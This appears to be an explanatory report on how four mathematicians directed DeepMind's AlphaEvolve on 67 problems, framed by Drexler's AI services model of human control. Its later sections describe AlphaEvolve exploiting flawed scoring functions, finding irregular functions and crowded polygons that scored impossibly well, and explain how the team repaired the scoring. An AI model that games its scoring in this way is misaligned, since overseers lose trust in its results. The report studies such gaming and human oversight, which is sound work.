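# How mathematicians directed AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems, and what the case shows about human control of AI services

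## The 2025 project and the question of who was in charge

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite computer programs and a fixed scoring function to select which programs to keep. In 2025 four mathematicians ran it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They were Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a professor at Brown University, and Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles. On about a third of the problems, the system slightly improved on the best published result.

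The project also bears on an argument about what very capable AI will look like. Much of the writing on AI risk describes it as a single agent that plans and acts to achieve its own goals. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that people could get the same capabilities from a large collection of services, each with a limited task. People would then keep the strategic direction, deciding which goals to pursue, what counts as success, when to stop and what to do with the result.

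AlphaEvolve looks like a service of the kind Drexler had in mind. It is less obvious that the four mathematicians really held the strategic direction. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaEvolve in its abstract as a tool for "autonomously discovering novel mathematical constructions". Its conclusions credit the best results to human expertise combined with the system's computing power, and report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user knew the subject. Both descriptions could be true of different parts of the work, and checking this requires going through the project decision by decision.

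### The people, the dates and the results

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the four began in January 2025, took up a new problem every day or two, and had tried all 67 by late May. At least one entry must have come later, because the published list includes the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in July. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May, according to the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, a Catalan institute where Gómez-Serrano had been a member. The paper appeared on 3 November 2025, and Georgiev and colleagues posted a third version, 81 pages long, on 22 December.

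Quanta Magazine reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, each time by a small amount, and equalled it for 36. It fell short on the other eight. Georgiev and colleagues describe the outcome less precisely in their abstract, writing that the system rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and found better ones in several. Although "several" understates 23, the two accounts are consistent, since 36 is just over half of 67.

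What the system had to find, in nearly every case, was a construction: an explicit mathematical object, such as a set of points or a function, whose existence proves a bound. One of the problems on the list concerns functions f that are never negative. Slide a copy of f past its mirror image, multiply the two and add up, which gives the convolution

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx.

The problem concerns the ratio of the highest value of this for t between −1/2 and 1/2 to the square of the area under f between −1/4 and 1/4. The ratio is always at least a constant C, whose exact value is unknown. C cannot be larger than the ratio for any particular f, so every f gives an upper bound on C. The function 1/√(2x + 1/2) on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 gives π/2, about 1.5708, which mathematicians once conjectured was the best possible bound. A numerical search later brought the bound down to 1.50992,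 and AlphaEvolve lowered it further. Earlier work had shown that C is at least 1.28.

A bound of this sort is one-sided. The example shows that a value can be reached, but a better example may exist. Georgiev and colleagues say that for many of their problems AlphaEvolve could address only one of the two sides, because it looks for examples and does not prove statements about all possible examples.

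The 67 problems include solved as well as unsolved ones. Where a proof already shows that the known answer is optimal, as with the Olympiad question, a match is the best possible result. The 36 matches in the tally include both these cases and problems where a better answer may exist but the system did not find one.

The size of an improvement varies too. Take a prime number p and the p³ points whose three coordinates are whole numbers modulo p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a line in every direction, and the task is to make it as small as possible. Mathematicians already had sets of about p³/4 + 7p²/8 points, with an error no larger than some constant times p. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set that proves the bound

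p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

With p = 101 that comes to 266,501 points out of 1,030,301. The two large terms are the same as before, and only the remainder has improved. This is a real result, but a specialist would call it a refinement. Georgiev and colleagues judge the whole project similarly. They say AlphaEvolve was good at finding constructions that current mathematics could already have reached if someone had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas, but they think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

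The project stands out for its speed. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas he and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two. This comparison is his own estimate, and nobody tested it by having experts work on the same problems. But it fits the pace of the work, since no team of four could have managed 67 problems between January and the summer by traditional methods.

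The record includes failures, which is unusual in this area and makes it better evidence about human control. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models in mathematics were producing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly, and they describe where the system needed help. The weakness is that all four were participants describing their own division of labour with the system. Two worked for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, and the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica describes Gómez-Serrano as helping to develop it.

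### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is easiest to understand by comparison with an older method, local search. Suppose someone wants to join as many pairs of 50 dots with lines as possible, without forming a triangle or a closed circuit of four lines. A drawing's score is the number of lines, minus a penalty for each forbidden triangle or circuit. A local search starts from a random drawing, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. It stops when no such change helps, and its final drawing may be well short of the best one.

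AlphaEvolve searches too, but among programs that produce drawings. As Georgiev and colleagues describe it, a run goes like this:

1. A person describes the problem in a prompt, usually writes the scoring function, and may add hints, which can be mathematical advice, code or literature. The run begins with a few simple programs.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better-scoring programs in its current population.
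3. The language model, a version of Google's Gemini, receives these programs together with the prompt and writes altered versions of them.
4. The scoring function runs every new program within a fixed time limit and gives it a number.
5. The higher scorers become the basis of the next generation, and the cycle returns to step 2.

People do their work before the cycle starts and after it ends. In between, it can go through thousands of programs with nobody watching. The scoring function is ordinary code that gives the same program the same score each time, so the language model's errors do little damage. A program that crashes or produces a poor drawing gets a low score and is dropped. A flaw in the scoring function can do more damage, because a program that exploits it to score well is kept.

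AlphaEvolve searches for programs that generate mathematical objects instead of searching for the objects directly, although calling a language model takes vastly more computation than adding a line to a drawing. Georgiev and colleagues' reason is that good mathematical objects often have short descriptions. The best drawing on 50 dots, called the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, and a few lines of code can generate it. Most of the mediocre drawings on which a local search gets stuck have no such description, so searching among programs makes it more likely to find objects with structure. Many different programs may also produce the same best object, which gives the search more ways to find it.

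That reasoning is weaker when scoring a candidate takes little compute, because a traditional search can then do better by testing far more candidates. The team therefore used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, each evolved program is itself a search routine that gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can. In generalizer mode, one program has to give good constructions for many problem sizes. The team normally used search mode when it wanted a good construction and did not mind how the program found it.

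AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that worked on the same principle but with tighter limits. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from a small language model, and could only handle scoring that finished within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and allows scoring that runs for hours on many machines. Its prompts also include far more context, whereas FunSearch's included only earlier solutions. This last change may be the most important for the question of control, because it let users influence the search with their advice.

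AlphaEvolve does best when the score rises gradually as a candidate improves, and Georgiev and colleagues report several failures on problems where it did not. The system also does better on families of related problems, such as packing shapes of various sizes, than on isolated ones.

The same applies outside mathematics. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, in use for more than a year, recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company said one advantage of the rule is that it is code engineers can read, debug and predict. The mathematicians did not always have this advantage, because programs from search mode are hard to interpret. People can instead study the construction that the program found.

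### Drexler's AI services model

Drexler proposed to begin with the things that people want done. In his model, which he named comprehensive AI services, general intelligence consists of an open-ended supply of AI services, including the service of developing new ones. His report was a response to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what might happen if a machine far more intelligent than any human pursued a goal of its own. Drexler thought it was a mistake to begin with a mind, as Bostrom had.

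Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A large service usually uses smaller ones. An intelligent system could also act without a client, and Drexler grants that it then makes more sense to talk about the system's goals.

Drexler's model rests mostly on the idea of a bounded task. He lists four things that ordinary software objectives limit: the purpose, the scope of action, the resources and the permissible side-effects. His most frequent example is machine translation. A translation system only has to translate the text it is given. It may need knowledge of chemistry, history and slang to do this well, and a superintelligent translator might have more of that knowledge than any human, but its task would be no larger. Because a task can be bounded without limiting the system's knowledge, Drexler can claim that services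 could be both extremely capable and safe.

In the safety half of his argument, Drexler disputes Bostrom's proposal that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same intermediate ones: to stay in existence, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, develop better technology and acquire resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that reach into an indefinite future, but thinks it fails for tasks of limited scope and duration. A translation system that spent effort on gathering resources would waste computation without translating any better, so developers who optimise for cost as well as quality would eliminate this behaviour. He also draws on Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which would mean that a highly intelligent system can have a very small goal.

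Drexler's case depends on his belief that essentially all the practical tasks people want from AI come in bounded pieces, or can be divided into them. He gives examples, such as the many separate jobs that make up medical research, but no proof, and critics have questioned him on this point. He also concedes that someone could assemble services into a dangerous agent, on purpose or by accident.

Drexler counts some agents as service providers. A self-driving car, for example, perceives, plans and acts, but only to drive a particular passenger to a particular place. He worries, as Bostrom did, about agents whose goals concern the state of the world at large and are never finished. He also denies that many services add up to one big agent. Someone using several systems can ask one for a proposal and a rival system for criticism, which isn't possible with a single agent. He argues that this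 makes the two arrangements different in structure, however similar their abilities are.

In this model, Drexler separates three roles for people in research on AI itself. Participation means acting inside the research loop, where a person may slow it down. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching, for example, how resources flow and what the products can do, so that people can step in when something looks unsafe. He wanted to show that research could be fast without being uncontrolled, because people could leave the loop and still guide and monitor it from outside. He expects people to be more closely involved in applications that act on the world, because working out what the client wants is part of the job.

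Drexler makes a related argument about strategy. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, the need for speed can force people to hand decisions to machines. Strategic decisions are slower and the stakes are higher, and a system able to make excellent decisions could just as well offer excellent options. People can then choose among the options and lose little by doing so, and Drexler expects senior decision makers to insist on this. A mathematics project can hardly confirm this forecast, which is about incentives and institutions. But the AlphaEvolve case can test a narrower claim that the forecast relies on, that people who only guide a system from outside the loop still determine what it produces.

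Two passages in the 2019 report come very close to describing AlphaEvolve. One sketches how AI might do engineering design. The core system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints, while a library stores earlier designs for reuse. Two other AI services surround this core. One talks with the client, and the other turns the client's informal wishes into a technical specification. AlphaEvolve has almost exactly the same core. In 2025 it largely lacked the specification service, and the mathematicians did that work themselves when they turned a problem from the literature into a scoring function.

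In the other passage Drexler notes that automated search still required people to define the space to be searched. He expects that defining new search spaces and new tasks will depend on human insight "for some time to come", but gives no date. If he is right about the reason, people did their share of the work with AlphaEvolve because the technology could not yet do it, and that share might shrink. It could last, though, if people keep it because they want it. The services model predicts human direction in either case, so it is important to know which explanation a given case supports.

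Four years after the report, with large language models now at the centre of AI, Drexler judged that his abstract model of how AI is developed and organised still fitted quite well, though the technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. AlphaEvolve is an example of that divergence. In 2019 he expected different services to run on substantially distinct systems, each with its own competence, but the language model inside AlphaEvolve is a general one that can also write essays or answer medical questions. AlphaEvolve's task is bounded by the prompt, the scoring function and the time limits around the model. People supplied most of these, and could have designed them badly.

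### Seven decisions and three questions

Drexler's three roles are too coarse to settle who directed the project. A mathematician who spends a day writing a scoring function and one who glances at the final score are both giving guidance in his sense, but the first has far more influence on the result. This report therefore divides the work on a problem into seven decisions, listed below roughly in the order they come up. Neither Drexler nor Georgiev and colleagues use this division, and someone else might divide the work differently.

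| Decision | What it covers in the AlphaEvolve project |
|---|---|
| Problem | Which question to take from the literature, and in what form to pose it |
| Measure of success | The scoring function, and the standard a result must meet to count as genuine |
| Advice | The hints in the prompt: known results, papers, code, suggestions about method |
| Search method | Search mode or generalizer mode, and the strategy inside each evolved program |
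| Resources and stopping | The language model, the number of processors, the time limits, the end of a run |
| Interpretation | What an output means, whether it is new, and whether a proof of it holds |
| Next question | What to try once a result, or a failure, is in hand |

Each decision raises three questions. The first is whether a person or the system made it. In several rows the answer is both. For example, people chose the mode, and the language model wrote the search strategy inside each program.

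People often delegate decisions without losing control. A professor who lets a student pick the method, for example, can still overrule the student. Control therefore depends not only on who made a decision but also on whether a person could have reversed it, which requires someone to see it, understand it in time and act on it. If a strategy is buried in several hundred lines of evolved code, people may not understand it in time, even if anyone is free to stop the run.

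The last question is whether the outcome depended on the decision. A person may make a decision and remain free to change it, even though the search would have arrived at the same construction anyway. Control over such a decision matters little. The ideal evidence would come from running the same problem twice and changing only that decision. Georgiev and colleagues did this in a few places. Elsewhere, we have to rely on their judgement of what helped.

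Their comparison of language models shows that the answers can vary even within one row of the table. On the convolution problem described above, they ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per unit of input text and 30 times as much per unit of output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published bound for less money, with a total language model cost of a few dollars. Runs with 20 parallel threads also used more calls than runs with two, but passed the bound much sooner. People made these choices and could have changed them for the next run, but the choices mostly affected how long the work took and how much it cost.

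The choice of model mattered more for Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, because the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. The mathematicians had again chosen the model and were free to change it, but this time their choice limited what they could find.

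## Who chose the problems

Georgiev and colleagues list 65 numbered problems and two bonus experiments, 67 in all, which they say they took from the mathematical literature. Google DeepMind's first report on AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, covered some of them, and the team describes the longer list as broader, harder and more important. The team says very little about how it chose these problems from the literature. But the four mathematicians set out to report everything they tried, so the list is at least a full record of what they chose.

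| How the problem reached the list | Number | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| An AI literature search | 1 | Difference bases |
| A suggestion from a person outside the team | 4 | Flat polynomials, spherical designs, Rudin's problem, ring loading |
| Invented by the team | 1 | A logic puzzle |
| No account, but the entry cites a team member's research on the problem done without AlphaEvolve | 6 | Sendov's conjecture, arithmetic Kakeya, factoring factorials, Erdős discrepancy, grids without isosceles triangles, "no 5 on a sphere" |
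| No account and no such citation | 55 | All the others |

So for 61 of the 67 entries the team does not explain who proposed the problem. (One of the 61 is a guessing game that the team almost certainly devised itself.)

The six entries that cite a team member's own research suggest how the team chose some of the problems, though the citations may not show every such connection. Tao had proved Sendov's conjecture for all polynomials of sufficiently high degree. The conjecture states that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie within distance 1 of the origin, then each zero has a critical point, where the derivative is zero, within distance 1 of it. Tao had also co-written a 2025 paper on splitting N! into N factors so that the smallest factor is as large as possible. Wagner and three co-authors had found 110 points on a 64 by 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. They guessed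 that 112 was possible but failed to find such a set in many months of trying. The team never gives these connections as its reason for choosing the problems, but they very likely played a part.

For many of the other problems, the citations suggest where the team looked. At least six entries cite the Erdős Problems website, a public collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Five cite web pages where Erich Friedman keeps the best known packings and arrangements of points. Catalogues like these suit such a project because they state each question briefly and often give the record to beat. A citation doesn't prove that the team first found the problem there.

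The team decided that the project should test what AlphaEvolve could do as well as try to break records, and it picked some problems only as tests. It included four classical inequalities as a benchmark, although mathematicians already knew the best constants, and it tried the prime number theorem as a first experiment in analytic number theory.

### Suggestions from outside the team

Junyan Xu suggested the flat-polynomials problem on a public forum for users of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The problem is to find how close to constant the size of a polynomial can stay as its variable moves around the unit circle, if every coefficient is +1 or −1. Georgiev and colleagues thank Xu for the idea but say they were already pursuing it independently, so his suggestion probably didn't change the list of problems.

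Joaquim Ortega-Cerdà suggested two problems about functions on spheres. Goran Žužić, who was not on the team, suggested the ring loading problem, which comes from routing traffic around a communication network. He also supplied the code for the scoring function, which measured success. The team still had to accept his problem and decide to run it.

The difference-bases problem came from a custom literature-search pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5. A difference basis for the numbers from 1 to n is a set of integers such that each of those numbers is the difference of two members of the set. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6, for example, since 1 = 1 − 0, 2 = 6 − 4, 3 = 4 − 1, 4 = 4 − 0, 5 = 6 − 1 and 6 = 6 − 0. Mathematicians want the set to be small, and they measure it by the ratio

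(size of the set)² / n.

For {0, 1, 4, 6} the ratio is 16/6, about 2.667. The previous record was a set of 128 integers that works for n = 6166 and has a ratio of 2.6571. The lowest value the ratio can approach is unknown, but it is at least 2.434. Every new set gives an upper bound on that value, which makes this the sort of problem AlphaEvolve can work on.

Georgiev and colleagues devote three sentences to the pipeline. They name it as the origin of the problem, thank Daniel Zheng for his support with it, and say they plan to explore further suggestions from AI tools, including open problems. They do not report how many problems the pipeline produced, what instructions it had or how many of its suggestions they turned down. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a person picked difference bases from a long list or took the first suggestion.

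AlphaEvolve improved on published results for three of the five problems that outsiders suggested: difference bases (after the team gave it some code), spherical designs and ring loading. It did so for about a third of the whole list. Five problems are far too few to show that outsiders choose better, and people probably suggest problems they expect to suit the tool.

### How AlphaEvolve limited the choice

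The team chose the problems without input from AlphaEvolve, but the system's design ruled out most of mathematics. AlphaEvolve needs a score it can improve, preferably in small steps. There is no obvious way to score, for example, the question of whether two algebraic structures are essentially the same.

A person can sometimes devise a score for a problem that has no obvious one. Erdős and András Gyárfás asked whether every finite network in which each point has at least three connections must contain a closed circuit whose length is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. The team turned this yes-or-no question into an optimisation problem by penalising a network for each such circuit, so that a network with no penalty would be a counterexample. The team tried networks of up to 40 points and found no counterexamples.

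The team also used AlphaEvolve on only one side of many problems, such as the lower bound but not the upper bound. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593 by finding an arrangement. The upper bound is 868, and the team had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to prove strong upper bounds.

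Whether AlphaEvolve can work on a bound depends on mathematics that people have already done. An upper bound on how densely spheres can fill space is a statement about all possible packings, which cannot be proved by searching for example packings. But Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had already proved that any function satisfying certain conditions gives such a bound, so the team could have AlphaEvolve search for a good function. The results were competitive with earlier ones but did not set a qualitatively new state of the art.

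In other cases the team adjusted the question to fit the system. The Szemerédi–Trotter problem is to arrange points and lines in the plane so that as many points as possible lie on as many lines as possible. Checking whether a point lies exactly on a line requires exact arithmetic, so the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This excluded some arrangements that cannot be reproduced under those restrictions. Rudin's problem is whether certain wave patterns on a sphere can avoid high peaks. Finding the height of the peaks takes a lot of computation, so the team began with the average of the fourth power of the wave, which is easier to compute, although a pattern can score well on that average and still have a high peak. The team made both changes knowingly, but would have had less reason to make them working by hand.

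The authors' taste may also explain why the list is so narrow. Most of the problems come from analysis, combinatorics and geometry, and none come from algebraic topology. Quanta Magazine describes Tao's own research as running from analytic number theory through analysis to algorithms for medical imaging, which is unusually broad but still concentrated in certain areas. The fields on the list also have many questions about the largest or smallest possible object, which suit AlphaEvolve. Because the authors' interests and the system's requirements overlap so much, we can't tell from the list which of them kept other subjects out. The problems chosen by a team of topologists with access to AlphaEvolve would be a better test.

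AlphaEvolve also widened the choice of problems, since the four could take up questions outside their own expertise. Georgiev and colleagues say they stopped at 67 because of limits on human time and the paper's length, not computing power. If so, people's attention was the scarce resource, which is a good reason to build a pipeline for finding problems.

### Families of related problems

Many entries belong to groups, including five problems on Sendov's conjecture and its relatives, five on convolutions like the one described earlier, and three on moving a sofa around corners. One reason is that a search method that works for one number of points in one dimension often works for another, so the team got better results by combining several cases in one experiment. The team expected this in a problem about the ratio between the largest and smallest distances in a set of points, so it ran several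 sizes and dimensions together.

The team also had a mathematical reason for choosing the Sendov group. Gerhard Schmeisser and Julius Borcea had each proposed a conjecture that implies Sendov's. These stronger conjectures could be false even if Sendov's is true, and the team chose them partly in the hope of finding a counterexample. It found none. For Borcea's conjecture, which has a parameter p, the team concentrated on p = 1. AlphaEvolve took no part in these decisions about research strategy, which are the kind a supervisor might make for a student.

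People usually fixed the individual cases too. In the packing problem, where identical shapes must fit inside a larger copy of the same shape, they selected dozens of combinations of shape and number. In some problems they gave AlphaEvolve a small amount of freedom. For difference bases, they let it choose n, since any n gives a valid bound. They also let it choose m, within limits, when they asked for sets of whole numbers modulo m in which no two members differ by a perfect square or, in a second version, by a perfect cube. Its best results used the same two values of m, 205 and 91, as the earlier literature.

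The choice of cases affects what the count of 23 improvements means. In the Heilbronn problem, the task is to place points in a region so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The team tried many combinations of region and number of points. AlphaEvolve beat the record for 11 points in an equilateral triangle but none for the square. Quanta Magazine probably counts an entry as improved if any of its cases improved, so an entry with dozens of cases would have had dozens of chances. Another team could have reported a higher or lower success rate with the same system just by grouping its problems differently.

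### The "AlphaEvolve-hard" label

Georgiev and colleagues propose that tools like AlphaEvolve could one day assess the difficulty of large classes of bounds and conjectures. Researchers would run the system on each one and semi-automatically label those on which it makes little progress "AlphaEvolve-hard". They could mark others as promising for further theoretical or computational work. The authors hope this would direct research effort more effectively.

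This would give the system more influence over the choice of problems than it had in 2025, because its failures would help determine where people work next. Whether that is a good idea depends on what a failure means, and the team's record shows that failures can mean very different things.

Sometimes AlphaEvolve could not improve on a solution because no better one exists. One Erdős problem asks for the largest set of numbers up to N such that, for any a and b in the set, ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. The numbers that leave remainder 7 on division by 25 have this property, since 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25. AlphaEvolve found this set easily but could not find a larger one. Shortly before the team finished its paper, Mehtaab Sawhney proved that no larger set exists for all sufficiently large N.

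On another problem, which compares the number of sums with the number of differences in a set of integers, AlphaEvolve fell short of a known result. Mathematicians already had a construction that gives an exponent of 1.2715, but AlphaEvolve, without hints, reached only about 1.21 in a few hours. The first problem the team tried also went badly, which the team blames on its own inexperience. The method it developed afterwards improved the published bounds for the other four problems in the same group. A label assigned in January 2025 would have mainly reflected the team's inexperience.

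A list of AlphaEvolve-hard problems would therefore need to state who ran the system, for how long and with what advice. With those details the proposal could still work, and the list might be useful even if its labels were often wrong, as long as researchers treated them as a rough guide. But people might skip the details and avoid a problem because of its label, when an expert with a better prompt could have made progress quickly.

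### What an accepted AI suggestion changes

People chose the problems throughout the 2025 project. The four mathematicians had to accept every problem before a run could begin, and they could easily change their minds, because they had spent only a few hours preparing a problem that went nowhere. For 61 entries, there is no account of which person thought of the problem, but that is no reason to think that AlphaEvolve did.

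The difference bases problem does not change this answer. It is short and has a literature that a mathematician can check, so the team could judge the pipeline's suggestion as well as it could judge Ortega-Cerdà's. The pipeline probably did change which problems the team considered. Xu's suggestion did not, since the team was already working on that problem. By this measure, the AI tool influenced the list more than Xu, a human adviser, did, although it could not add problems to the list itself.

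One suggestion among 67 matters little. Suggestions would matter more if a pipeline supplied most of the list, as may happen when later systems select problems from large published collections. People could then approve every item and still end up with a research programme that mostly reflects how the search ranked the literature. Drexler argues that people lose little by choosing among options a machine offers, but this holds only if they see enough options and sometimes refuse them. The number of suggestions the mathematicians rejected, and their reasons, would be useful evidence.

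## Who wrote the scoring functions, and how the system exploited them

Once the team had accepted a problem, the mathematicians usually wrote its scoring function themselves, with occasional help such as Žužić's code for ring loading. AlphaEvolve could not change the scoring function, a restriction that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fixed feature of the system. That study followed 11 outside mathematicians, who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months.

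The team occasionally gave AlphaEvolve control over part of the measurement. One benchmark was the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which compares the size of a function with the size of its Fourier transform. To score a function, the code had to cut it off at some distance and replace it with a series of flat steps. In some runs, the team let AlphaEvolve choose the cut-off and the number of steps, so the system influenced the precision of its own scores. This is safe only if the scoring function allows for the worst error that a bad choice could cause.

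### From a question to a number

The kissing number (how many unit spheres fit around a central one) is a whole number, so a search cannot improve it in small steps. The team therefore fixed the number of spheres in advance and asked AlphaEvolve for that many directions. The scoring function put the centre of a sphere at distance 2 from the origin in each direction, so every sphere touched the central one and only overlaps had to be scored. Two unit spheres overlap when the distance d between their centres is less than 2. The loss was the sum of 2 − d over all overlapping pairs, so a loss of zero means that the spheres fit.

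The flat version, with circles instead of spheres, is easy to work out by hand. Two centres at distance 2 from the origin with an angle θ between them are 4 sin(θ/2) apart. Six evenly spaced circles have 60° between neighbours, so neighbouring centres are exactly 2 apart and the loss is 0. With seven circles, the angle falls to about 51.4° and neighbouring centres are about 1.736 apart. Each of the seven neighbouring pairs adds about 0.264 to the loss, which totals about 1.85. No other arrangement of seven circles has a lower loss, so seven do not fit.

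Whoever writes the formula also chooses which wrong answers count as nearly right. If six circles fit and someone adds a seventh exactly on top of one of them, the loss is 2. Sliding the extra circle halfway towards the next one lowers the loss to about 1.93, and spreading all seven evenly lowers it to 1.85. A scoring function that counted overlapping pairs would rank these arrangements in the opposite order, because they have one, two and seven overlapping pairs.

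Georgiev and colleagues report a 593-sphere arrangement in 11 dimensions, one sphere more than the previous record. It has 175,528 pairs of outer spheres, and no pair may overlap. The loss should be zero when none do, but computers store decimals to a limited number of digits, so it often comes out as a tiny positive number. The team found that a loss below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough, because they could then use simple mathematical results to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

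A test with triangles shows how such an argument can work. Suppose someone rounds the coordinates of the centres and scales them up to whole numbers. The points are then no longer all at the same distance from the origin. But suppose the smallest distance between any two points is at least as large as the largest distance from the origin. In the triangle formed by the origin and any two points, the side opposite the origin is then at least as long as each of the others, so the angle at the origin is at least 60°. That angle is just large enough to keep the two spheres from overlapping. Moving each point directly toward or away from the origin until it is at distance 2 leaves the angles unchanged and gives an exact arrangement. The squared distances in the test are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them without rounding. If any pair fails, even narrowly, someone has to adjust the points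 or find a different argument.

### Gradual scores and counts

To illustrate AlphaEvolve's need for a gradual score, Georgiev and colleagues use the problem of whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. The obvious score is the number of touching pairs, or minus infinity if any cylinders overlap. Almost every arrangement would then score zero or minus infinity, because two cylinders that just miss each other count the same as two that are far apart.

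The team used the distances between the cylinders' axes instead. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so the loss was the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs. Small movements now changed the loss, which the team reports made the search faster and more successful. Within two hours AlphaEvolve brought the loss for seven cylinders down to about 10⁻²³. Other mathematicians had already proved that seven cylinders can all touch one another, with calculations that took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another. Comparing these times unfairly favours AlphaEvolve, because the earlier calculations ended in a proof. The team says only that similar techniques could turn AlphaEvolve's answer into a proof.

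With eight cylinders, AlphaEvolve could not get the loss below 0.003, possibly because there are more conditions than ways to vary the arrangement. Ignoring movements of the whole arrangement, n cylinders can vary in 4n − 6 independent ways and must satisfy one condition for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Seven cylinders have 22 ways to vary and 21 conditions, whereas eight have 26 ways and 28 conditions. The team took the stalled loss as a hint that seven is the maximum. If they had only counted touching pairs, they would have learned much less about how close the search had come.

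When the quantity of interest was a whole number, the team could add a fraction to it. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the aim was to find a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which certain sums stay between −2 and 2. The score was the length of the sequence before the first violation, plus a fraction that depended on how many of the sums ending at the next position broke the limit. Two sequences of the same length could therefore have different scores.

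One of the mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues tried to do the same for a problem about covering a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. The mathematician suggested that a score of 5.1 could mean six hyperplanes that nearly reduce to five, but cautioned that in this kind of problem an answer that is 99% right can look very different from a completely right one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a high penalty for whatever the hyperplanes missed, so that the search could pass through imperfect answers and still favour perfect ones.

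A penalty like this has to be large enough that breaking the rule never raises the score. In the Erdős problem about sets of numbers in which ab + 1 always has a square factor, the team defined the score as the fraction of the numbers up to N that the set contained, minus the number of pairs that broke the rule. The fraction can't exceed 1 and each bad pair subtracts 1, so any set with a positive score is valid.

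Cruder scores sometimes worked too. In the problem of packing n squares into a unit square to maximize their total side length, any invalid arrangement scored minus infinity. AlphaEvolve still matched the best known arrangements for seven values of n between 10 and 50, though it did not for some larger values.

### Exploits of approximate measurement

An exploit is a candidate that scores highly because of a flaw in the scoring function and does not solve the intended problem. Many of the exploits in the 2025 project arose because the mathematical question was about exact quantities, or about infinitely many points, while the code checked approximate quantities at finitely many points.

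The team's very first problem produced an exploit. It asks how large the following ratio can be:

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians had proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function f, and the scoring function estimated the integrals from the values of f at a limited number of points. This works for smooth functions, but other functions can behave quite differently between those points. In an extreme case, a function that equals 0 at the sampled points and 1 everywhere else has an estimated area of 0. The ratio divides by the square of the area, so underestimating the area makes the ratio too high. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that had impossibly high scores.

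Georgiev and colleagues did not repair this scoring function, but they say they would now allow only step functions with a bounded height and a fixed step width. The area under such a function is the sum of the heights times the width, so the function cannot vary undetected between the sampled points. The same restriction had worked on the four related problems.

AlphaEvolve also exploited the scoring function for a question by Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at equal distances from it. The first version of the function treated distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so the function counted their distances as equal.

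To fix this, the team scaled every polygon to the same overall size and divided each vertex's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If some vertices are a tiny distance s apart, their distances from a faraway vertex typically differ by about s. Dividing by s² gives an error of about 1/s, so crowding the vertices together now makes the score worse. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others equally far from it, which mathematicians had already found, but none in which every vertex has four.

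Sometimes the team closed a loophole in advance. The closest points of two nearly parallel cylinders may be extremely far away, where numerical errors can make the cylinders appear to touch, so the team accepted only contacts inside a cube with sides of length 100.

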